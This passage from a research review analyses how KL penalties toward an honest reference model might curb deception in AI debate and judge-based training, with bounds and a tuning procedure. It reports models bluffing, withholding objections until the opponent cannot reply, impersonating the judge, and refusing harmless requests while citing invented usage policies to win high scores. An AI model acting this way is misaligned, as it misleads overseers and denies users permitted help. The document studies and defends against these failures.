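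Two smaller experiments bear on how strong the KL penalty should be. Debates against frozen critics did no better than training without an opponent, so a penalty strong enough to stop Bob from learning might remove the benefit of debate. That result was preliminary, and Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N debates found little gain from optimising the critic. In the other experiment, the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, and skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the errors training amplifies are the shared ones.

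### Word limits on the critic

The word limit on critiques and rebuttals did keep the Gemini debates stable. Kenton and colleagues stated the limit in the prompt and subtracted a penalty proportional to any excess, but left private reasoning unrestricted. In preliminary runs without a limit, Alice's accuracy collapsed. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words showed similar dynamics and similar peaks. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language, and he sometimes dominated the game without reducing Alice's accuracy.

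A short critique can still decide a debate. In one transcript, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a cubic equation had three real roots whenever its derivative had real roots. Bob identified the mistake in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against Alice.

However, a word limit prevents only some kinds of manipulation. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its answers to under fifty words and removing its private reasoning, Bob relied mainly on bluffs, which fit easily into a short critique. This judge was more reliable when Alice could rebut the critique, and her accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge. The rebuttals did not make the players more honest, since Alice used hers to accuse Bob in capital letters.

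Limiting the prover's format did not work. When the researchers made Alice, working alone, present her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. They suspect the format left her less capacity for the mathematics. Limiting the critic instead avoids this loss because developers keep only Alice's solution.

### Debates on the MATH benchmark

In July 2026, another team published debates in which the critic became more dishonest while the proposer's answers improved. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder questions of MATH, a school-mathematics benchmark. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and a judge accepted or rejected it. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic had the last word. The team used two judges, the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B and the same Qwen model as the debaters.

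The proposer's accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the weak judge, accuracy under both versions of debate ended between that of training without a critic and that of training on verified answers. With the strong judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could already recognise correct answers almost perfectly. These curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for training without a critic.

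The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, even correct ones. In the longer version, it learned to agree with the proposer at first and then call the solution incorrect in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The strong judge's verdicts deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly. A note in the debaters' prompts about seeking the truth did not prevent this.

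The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected most of its correct work. The algorithm compares each solution with the average of eight attempts at the same question, so a correct solution only has to do better than the others. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, the correct ones still receive a positive signal.

A KL penalty on the proposer would weaken this effect. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly half the time, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. A reward gap of 0.08 between correct and wrong answers multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, so the optimal policy is right 69% of the time. If the judge instead accepted 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, the gap would be 0.6 and the optimal policy would be right 99.8% of the time. An anchor on the proposer therefore limits its accuracy more when the critic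 bluffs, which is a reason to anchor the critic as well.

The researchers used a standard policy-gradient method. They do not describe a KL penalty or report any divergence. They blame the game's rules, because the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference from their own results to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the questions, so the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement.

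### A prover that stayed at its anchor

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both players in prover–estimator debate, a newer protocol, with an explicit KL penalty. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses which claim to break down further, ideally the one the estimator has misjudged most. A trusted checker settles the final, simplest claim. The protocol's inventors designed it to stop a dishonest prover from hiding an error in a part of the argument too hard to examine.

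Guan and Hou used Llama 3.2 models with one billion parameters for both players, the estimator and the prover, and took their questions from a reading-comprehension test. Larger language models served as the checker. They trained the estimator on every iteration to match its probabilities to the checker's verdicts. They trained the prover on every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a KL penalty toward the base model, which allows about 20 prover updates over the planned maximum of 100 iterations.

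The prover's divergence stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations. According to the abstract, the agents learned to exploit the estimator, but the results mostly show that they learned very little. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they did not measure whether the prover was hiding errors.

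This is the only one of these debate studies to report a divergence, but it provides little evidence about anchoring. Guan and Hou do not give the strength of the penalty and ran no comparison without it, so the prover may have stayed close to the reference because of the penalty, the small number of updates or the noisy reward. They recommend stricter KL penalties for future joint training, but these would not help a prover that already barely changes. The prover stayed close to the reference but still did not produce good arguments. In one transcript, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

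### More convincing without being more correct

Two studies of a single model trained against a judge come closer to testing the penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained chat models to score highly with these smaller judges. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the chat models approached the maximum score in training while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower.

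Liu and colleagues then added a KL penalty toward the original chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The same hacking pattern appeared at every weight. They note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that the penalty had no measurable benefit when a better judge evaluated the results.

This is evidence against relying on a moderate penalty, but these weights are weaker than they look. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, so a weight of 0.1 reduces the objective by a tenth of a standard deviation per nat of divergence. If all the answers to a question score close to 9, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.01 points per nat. The penalty therefore weakens, relative to the judge's score, as the answers' scores become more alike. Liu and colleagues give no divergences for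 these runs, so it is unclear how closely any weight held the model to its reference. The reference was also an ordinary chat model, not one chosen for its honesty.

In these runs, which had no KL penalty, judges that reasoned before scoring only seemed to solve the problem. The large model's ratings rose along with the reward, but Liu and colleagues found that the Llama model had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite a usage policy it had made up, mark the end of its response and add a note praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected. The judge's instructions already told it to give very low scores to text written to manipulate it, and further changes to the instructions did not help. The same Llama model scored 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, above several much stronger models.

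Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used school math problems and checked the judge against a hidden answer key. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short answers without working through the problems, then judged those answers itself. After two rounds of training on its own verdicts, it approved 93.8% of its answers, up from 71.6%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The approval rate did not inflate when Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the answer key, so the problem came from the judge's reward rather than the training method.

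Zhou trained with DPO, which has a reference model built into its formula. If π* is the optimum under a KL penalty, the difference in reward between two answers equals β times the difference in their log-ratios. DPO uses this to predict which answer the judge prefers:

probability that a beats b = σ( β · [ ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) − ln(π(b)/ρ(b)) ] ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

In Zhou's data, an answer the judge accepted is always preferred to one it rejected. With β at 0.1, predicting this with 99% confidence requires the term in square brackets to reach 46 nats, so the loss does little to keep the policy near the reference. Zhou's training details include the value of β, but not which checkpoint served as the reference or how far the policy moved from it.

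Even a tight anchor might not have helped, because about 51% of the original model's responses were already wrong answers that the judge accepted. Training raised this to about 72%, which by the inequality for deceptive responses can take as little as 0.09 nats of divergence. Training surely moved the model further than that, but a KL limit tight enough to prevent this much hacking would have prevented almost any learning. Zhou measured correctness, not honesty, and a model that answers without working through the problem may not know that it is wrong.

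The errors also fooled other judges. In the most favourable of three runs, a panel of models from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, even though its verdict had to be unanimous. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's cut its acceptance of wrong answers to 1.2%, against 71.9% when Zhou merely told it to recompute. This method depends on a judge that can solve the problem, so it offers little protection on the questions people want oversight games for.

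### A direct test of an honest anchor

None of these studies trained an oversight game against a reference that anyone had checked for honesty.

| Study | Players that learn | KL penalty | Reference | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Two | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not given |
| MATH debates, July 2026 | Two | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not given |
| Guan and Hou | Two | Yes, strength not given | Base Llama model | Almost flat |
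| Liu and colleagues | One | Weights from 0 to 0.1 | Original chat model | Not given |
| Zhou | One | Part of DPO, β = 0.1 | Not specified | Not given |

In the closest result, Cundy and Gleave found that a strong penalty sometimes kept a model honest, but their model had no opponent and trained against a lie detector.

A direct test would repeat the same debate training with at least three reference models: one trained on vetted honest debates, one ordinary supervised model, and one trained to mislead. With only the honest reference, a good result might just mean that any penalty slows training enough to delay hacking. The test would also vary the penalty weight β, starting from zero, and whether the penalty applies to the prover, the critic or both.

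The researchers would need to record the divergence on each prompt and compare runs that had moved equally far from their references. That comparison would show whether a more honest reference helps more in real training than in the worst case, where it makes little difference.

They would also have to measure honesty separately from accuracy. In the MATH debates, the proposer's answers improved while the critic bluffed, so the run would have looked successful on accuracy alone. Neutral questions about the claims in each speech, like those Ren and colleagues use in MASK, could show whether a debater believed what it wrote. The tasks would need known answers that are not used in training. For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring results with a more powerful judge, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment, invented usage policies fooled that kind of judge.

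Each setting needs several long runs. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the large model's ratings began to rise sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a Gemma model, three of five runs learned to exploit the judge. If 60% of unanchored runs do so and anchoring has no effect, four anchored runs would all avoid it by chance 2.6% of the time.

Testing three references at three positive values of β, plus one setting without a penalty, would take ten settings, or 40 runs with four seeds each. The MATH debates cost roughly $250 per 100 steps, so 40 runs of 100 steps would cost about $10,000, and 40 runs of 1,000 steps about $100,000. Testing each player's anchor separately would multiply the cost. A test of this size could detect a critic that bluffs regularly, but not a debater that lies once in a million debates.

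## Choosing the penalty strength without honesty labels

Researchers can choose the penalty strength β by checking results on tasks with known answers, but developers who use an oversight game for its intended purpose don't have known answers to check against. They see only the judge's score and the divergence from the reference, and both rise as β falls, whether the debater is learning to argue better or to mislead.

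### How labels reveal the peak

The usual method is to optimise harder until true quality stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the best-known illustration of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, then fell.

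They measured distance as d = √KL and fitted two curves, with constants a and b that depend on the proxy:

gold gain under best-of-N = d · (a − b · d)

gold gain under reinforcement learning = d · (a − b · ln d)

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). It is fairly flat at the top, so a policy with twice the ideal KL divergence keeps 83% of the gain, but one with four times the ideal keeps none. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's functional form using N up to 1,000, then tested it with N up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

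Finding a, b and the peak requires gold scores, which the researchers had only because they had built the gold model. The proxy score does not start to fall at the peak, so it cannot be used to locate it.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At equal divergence from the initial policy, penalised policies scored higher on the proxy but no better on the gold model. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off sooner. The researchers cautioned that this result could be sensitive to other training settings, but if it holds, choosing β is much like choosing when to stop training.

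They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL budget found with one method does not suit the other. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and expected that the curves might no longer hold once models could. Kenton and colleagues have since seen a model trained without an opponent learn to impersonate its judge.

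### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern of hacking with language-model judges at every penalty weight they tried. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. They consider the plateau more important than the higher peak, because nobody can pick the best stopping point without labels.

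Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the KL budget should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and each of M comparisons tells the developer which of two responses is better. A share s of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. No policy within K nats of the reference can then gain more than

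σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)}).

The K term is the square-root bound that also applies to Gaussian errors. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. Increasing the divergence beyond about ln(2sM) nats therefore has no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy. If there are 300,000 comparisons and all are relevant, the limit is about 13 nats.

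To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The peak gain grew as the square root of ln M, a fit that explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. They used best-of-N and reweighted samples to imitate the KL-penalised optimum, and left policy training to future work.

The rule needs no honesty labels at tuning time, but it assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward. If M is zero, the bound is zero and optimisation does not help. A debate judge has some ability to follow arguments, which this model does not represent, so the rule does not give a budget for a frozen language-model judge.

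### Holding the divergence at a target

Since the same β can lead to different divergences, developers can instead choose a target divergence and let β adapt. A controller measures the average KL on each batch, raises β when the average is above the target and lowers it when the average is below. Ziegler and colleagues used this method in some experiments. It keeps working if the scale of the reward changes, and it lets developers apply the inequality for deceptive responses directly.

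The method assumes that somebody knows the right KL target. It also lowers β until the policy's KL from the reference reaches that target, even when the policy can only reach it through deception. Suppose the reference answers honestly 99% of the time and fabricates 1% of the time, and the judge gives the fabrication 0.1 more reward. With β fixed at 0.1, the optimal policy fabricates 2.7% of the time. A controller with a target of 1 nat lowers β to about 0.025, and the policy fabricates 36% of the time.

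A one-sided controller avoids this. It raises β when the divergence passes a limit but never lowers β below a floor that the developers chose in advance. They still need a basis for choosing the limit and the floor.

### A budget from a tolerated deception rate

The inequality for deceptive responses can supply the limit. Developers choose the highest deception rate q that they would tolerate, estimate an upper bound p on the reference's rate, and compute the smallest divergence at which a policy could reach q. With q at 0.1% and p at one in a million, this is

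0.001 · ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats.

Any policy whose KL divergence from the honest reference model is below 0.0059 nats on a prompt deceives less than 0.1% of the time on that prompt. The table gives the KL limits for other cases.

| Tolerated deception | Reference deceives 1 in a million | Reference deceives 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0004 nats | 0.0011 nats |
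| 0.1% | 0.0059 nats | 0.013 nats |
| 1% | 0.082 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 10% | 1.06 nats | 1.75 nats |

A KL budget of 0.0059 nats leaves almost no room for learning. Even best-of-4 sampling, a very mild form of optimisation, has a KL divergence from the reference about 108 times as large. If the reward is a win probability, a policy within this budget can win at most 5.4 percentage points more often than the reference. Making the reference a thousand times more honest only doubles the budget.

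The budget is so small because it assumes that all the divergence goes into deception. If only a fraction did, developers could allow more divergence, but allowing 1 nat would require that fraction to be below 0.6%. Measuring the fraction requires honesty labels.

Applying the same tolerance to β gives a more usable number. At the ideal optimum, a response becomes at most exp(g/β) times as likely as under the reference, where g is how far its reward exceeds the reference's average reward on that prompt. To keep deception below q, it is enough that

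β ≥ g / ln(q/p).

With rewards between 0 and 1, g is at most 1, so in this example a β of 0.145 is always enough. The policy can still learn to give better honest answers at this β. Suppose the reference gives a hedged answer with reward 0.5 in 71% of cases and a well-argued one with reward 0.8 in 29%, and tells a lie with reward 1.0 once in a million. At β = 0.145, the optimal policy gives the well-argued answer 76% of the time and lies about once in 100,000 responses. Its divergence from the reference is 0.48 nats, about 80 times the guaranteed budget, but its lying rate is well within the tolerated deception rate.

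The floor depends on training ending near the ideal optimum, which a KL budget does not require. Developers can test one consequence without labels. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference would, so on each prompt

KL(π || ρ) ≤ (policy's reward − reference's reward) / β.

At β = 0.145, a policy whose win rate is 15 percentage points above the reference model's may diverge from it by at most 1.03 nats. In a game, both win rates must be measured against the same opponent. If a run exceeds the limit on divergence for any prompt, it has moved in a direction the reward does not justify, and its floor on β no longer guarantees anything. A run that stays within the limit may still be far from the optimum.

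If developers have the compute to sample repeatedly, capping the probability ratio to the reference is simpler. Best-of-1,000 sampling from the same reference keeps deception at or below 0.1%, even though its KL divergence from the reference can reach 5.9 nats, a thousand times the KL budget.

### Tuning on tasks with known answers

Developers could instead sweep β on mathematics or programming questions, where they can measure accuracy and check claims, and reuse the best setting on questions nobody can check. This assumes that, on both kinds of question, trained models gain about as much reward from exploiting the judge's mistakes and the reference model lies about as rarely.

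The assumption that β transfers from the calibration tasks is weakest on the hard questions, where it matters most. Suppose a lie earns 0.2 more reward than an honest answer on the calibration tasks, because the judge catches most lies there, and 0.5 more on the hard questions. If the reference lies once in a million responses on both, a β of 0.03 gives a deception rate of 0.08% on the calibration tasks and 95% on the hard questions, even though the model and the reference are the same.

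Transferring a KL target may be a little safer than transferring β. Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy. However, the peak moved when the proxy changed, and harder questions in effect make the judge worse.

Developers can estimate the transfer error by splitting the tasks with known answers into easy and hard ones, tuning the penalty strength on the easy ones, and only then testing it on the hard ones. If a strength that was safe on the easy tasks is unsafe on the hard ones, they have no grounds to assume it is safe on questions nobody can check.

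### Planted falsehoods

Developers can make their own honesty labels by planting lies. They take an honest argument, alter a quotation or a step of a proof, and keep both versions. This works even when nobody knows the answer to the question, because the developers know what they changed.

The judge's scores on planted lies show how much reward each lie gains, which gives an estimate of g for the floor on β. If the most successful lie scores 0.3 above the reference's average, the floor in the example above falls from 0.145 to 0.043. Developers should use the highest-scoring lie, not the average one, because training amplifies the lies that the judge rewards most.

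During training, developers can also divide the current policy's probability of each planted lie by the reference model's. If this ratio rises, training is making that lie more likely, even if the lie is still too rare to appear in samples. A sensible rule is to stop the run when the ratio for any planted lie passes q/p, or 1,000 in the example. Harmless changes of style also affect the ratio, so developers should compute both probabilities over only the altered words, with the honest text before them as context.

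This method assumes that the planted lies resemble those that training would find. People plant lies they can think of, but a policy may discover other tricks, such as Alice writing commentary in the judge's voice. The estimate of g is therefore too low whenever the best trick is missing from the collection. Setting g to 1 avoids underestimating it but gives a more restrictive penalty.

### Disagreement and outliers

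Several judges with different weaknesses should disagree more when a policy starts to exploit one of them. Developers can score the reference's and the trained policy's responses with the same panel, and raise β when disagreement about the trained policy's responses grows. This method fails when the judges share a weakness. The panel in Zhou's study still accepted more than half of the wrong answers after training, so agreement among its judges would have been falsely reassuring.

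Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses instead of disagreement. Their reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers that keeps only what helps predict preferences. They record where the supervised model's responses lie in this space, and flag a response from the trained policy if a statistical test gives it less than a 1% chance of belonging with them. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labeled as exploiting the reward stood out in this way.

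One proposal is to use the share of responses flagged by an outlier test as a guide for tuning β and early stopping. About 1% of the reference's own responses should be flagged by chance, so a share well above 1% would mean that β is too low. In an oversight game, though, the test would flag an honest argument that the reference would rarely find and miss an ordinary-looking lie. The method also needs a particular kind of reward model, whereas most debates use a language model as judge. It seems better suited to choosing which transcripts people should read than to setting β by itself.

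### A slower judge on a sample

A judge that is too slow to use at every training step may still be practical for a few thousand responses. It might be a stronger model, the same model with more votes and tools, or experts who have a day for each question. Developers compare its verdicts with the training judge's and stop when the training judge accepts too many answers that the slower judge rejects.

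The number of accepted responses the slower judge must check depends on how high an overturn rate developers will tolerate. If the judge overturns none of 300, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and overturning none of 3,000 lowers the limit to 0.1%. They would have to repeat the check for every value of β they compare.

The method assumes that the slower judge is right where the fast one is wrong. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the large model used as the standard of quality raised its ratings for responses that cited invented usage policies. A slower judge should therefore not only be larger than the training judge but also evaluate responses differently, for instance by checking each quotation against its source.

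### Cross-play between checkpoints

A debater's win rate against its current opponent is a poor measure of learning, because both may improve together. Kenton and colleagues therefore also played each saved version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice kept improving against a given Bob until about 40% of the way through the run, and Bob kept improving against a given Alice until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. Alice's accuracy on held-out problems levelled off at about the same time.

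A developer without labels could use cross-play against older opponents to decide when to stop training, or when a run at one β has settled enough to compare with another. This assumes that a debater that gets better at winning also gets better at arguing honestly. A debater that has found a trick also beats older opponents more often, so cross-play can show whether play is still changing but not whether it is honest.

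Matches between versions from different points in training can help detect forgetting. Irving and colleagues worried that honest debaters would stop practising how to expose lies. To check for this, developers could keep a few old or deliberately deceptive provers and test every new critic against them. If a critic misses a lie that its predecessor caught, it may be forgetting, regardless of its current win rate. Kenton and colleagues compared only versions 5% of the run apart, which is too close to reveal slow forgetting.

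The same runs contain other label-free signs. Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, although Alice had become more accurate. When Alice trained alone and learned to exploit the judge, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. But with the weakened judge, evaluations became shorter in every version of the game, including the one that kept its accuracy, so shorter evaluations are a reason to inspect a run but not enough reason to stop it.

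### Hedging against the judge's errors

Researchers who select among a model's samples at inference time, without further training, must also choose how hard to optimise. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hedging" for deliberately limiting this optimisation. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the setting at which the true reward peaks.

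The reasoning applies to the KL penalty too. Write λ for 1/β, and v for a response's true value. Differentiating the formula for the optimal policy gives

change in average v per unit of λ = covariance of v and r,

where r is the judge's reward and the covariance is over responses from the current policy. Lowering β helps as long as better answers still get higher scores among the responses that the policy now writes. True value stops rising when that correlation reaches zero, even if the judge was excellent on the reference's responses.

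Finding where the correlation is zero requires true values for a calibration sample, so hedging still needs labels. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a more powerful reward model or a language-model judge, which makes the method a systematic way to use a slower judge. Four hundred scored responses are enough to estimate a correlation near zero to within about 0.05. In one test, the proxy was made misleading only for its top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned method earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N.

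The covariance concerns average value, so a lie told once in 1,000 responses would hardly affect it. This rule can therefore prevent a decline in quality while missing rare deception.

### Why a sweep over β can mislead

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one peak or trough as optimisation increases. As Khalaf and colleagues state it, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, and this is too broad. Suppose responses are good, with value 1, only if the judge ranks them between the 50th and 80th percentiles or between the 98th and 99.99th, and all others have value 0. Under best-of-N, the chance of a good response is

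0.8^N − 0.5^N + 0.9999^N − 0.98^N.

It is 45% at N = 3, falls to 28% at N = 12, rises to 97% near N = 270 and drops to 37% at N = 10,000. Something similar could happen in a debate if the judge ranked modest honest arguments in the middle, bluffs above them, excellent arguments higher still and a few exotic tricks at the top. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss most of the benefit, while one who saw the second rise might trust the trend too long.

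Deception also rises steeply as β falls near the threshold. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.5, the policy's lies at β = 0.05 raise the average reward from the judge by only 0.011, which is easy to mistake for noise. A coarse sweep over β would go from a safe setting to one where the policy often lies, with no warning in between.

In a game, lowering β may not always move deception in the same direction. In the earlier prover–critic game, deception rose and then fell as β decreased. The prover's win rate stayed between 60% and 61% throughout, so a developer could not have detected these changes from win rates.

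A run at a low β may look honest because the model has not yet learned the trick, as in the experiments where ratings jumped only after hundreds of steps. Each value of β therefore needs several runs with different seeds, each as long as the planned final run.

### Auditing the critic and the judge before training

None of these methods can find a good β if the game does not reward honesty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes an audit to test whether it does before deployment. In the experiments, which were run without any training, a strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer with no critic.

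The judge's score was macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers so that a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Debate improved the score in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers.

| Strong model / judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks the claims itself, no critic | Judge checks the claims itself, with critic |
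|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at recognising wrong answers than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and when the judge also checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings without a significant gain, the critic had no meaningful lead and the judge checked less once a critic was present. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough.

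The evidence is thin. It covers only five pairings, and both conditions fail in the same two, so we can't tell whether either condition alone would be enough. The Qwen gain at the top of the table also shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler judge prompt.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also test mathematics and report that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One of the five is the gpt-oss pairing on mathematics, but the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when it saw only the proposed answer, so the critic did not help.

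The same post weakens the second condition. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers think much of the benefit may come from the judge deferring to a better classifier, although the questions the critic gets wrong are also likely to be harder. A judge can apparently perform the checking steps almost every time and still follow a mistaken critic.

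A commenter objected that macro-F1 can favour debate merely because debate makes judges approve fewer answers. Elasky and colleagues replied that judges guessing at random with the same approval rates would differ by only about one point in macro-F1. That seems to answer the objection for the large gains.

The audit is worth doing, with two changes. The researchers ran both checks on tasks with known answers, and comparing the critic with the judge requires them. But developers can check on any transcript whether the judge works through a claim on its own, and can test its independence by planting false critiques of honest arguments and counting how often it accepts them.

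They also have to repeat the audit during training, because a critic rewarded for rejections may stop resembling the one that passed. A KL limit helps because it constrains common behaviour much more tightly than rare behaviour. If the audited critic invents an error in 5% of its critiques of correct solutions, a limit of 0.1 nats on those prompts keeps that rate below about 17%.

### A procedure and its stopping rules

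The steps that seem defensible fit together in this order.

1. **Audit the game.** On tasks with known answers, check that the critic beats the unaided judge and that the judge resists planted false critiques. If either check fails, change the judge or the rules. A weaker penalty would only give the debaters more freedom to exploit the game.
2. **Estimate p and g.** Sample the reference on the game's own prompts to bound how often it tells lies that the judge accepts. Use planted lies to find the largest reward gap, or take the gap to be 1.
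3. **Compute a floor for β** from the tolerated deception rate. If the developers cannot bound p, they have no floor, and should not treat any β as a protection against rare deception.
4. **Start well above the floor and lower β slowly.** Near the threshold, steps of 10% are not too small. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, going from 0.05 to 0.045 nearly triples the rate of deception. Keep each setting until cross-play stops changing, and use several seeds.
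5. **Test the result once** on questions and with a slower judge that played no part in the tuning. Choosing the best of 20 runs by one judge's verdict is itself optimisation against that judge.

A run should stop, before it reaches any planned end, if one of the following happens:

- the divergence on a prompt exceeds what the reward gain justifies, and a reader finds a trick in the transcript;
- the policy's probability for a planted lie passes the tolerated multiple of the reference's;
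- the slower judge overturns more accepted answers than the tolerated rate allows;
- the critic loses to an old deceptive prover that earlier critics beat, or almost stops conceding on tasks where the prover is known to be right;
- the judge accepts more planted false critiques than it did in the audit.

Developers should then return to the last checkpoint that passed every test and find out what trick the policy had learned. Raising β and continuing to train would make the trick rarer, but the judge would still reward it. It is better to fix the judge so that it no longer accepts the trick, and then run a new audit, because changing the judge changes the reward gap used to set the floor on β.
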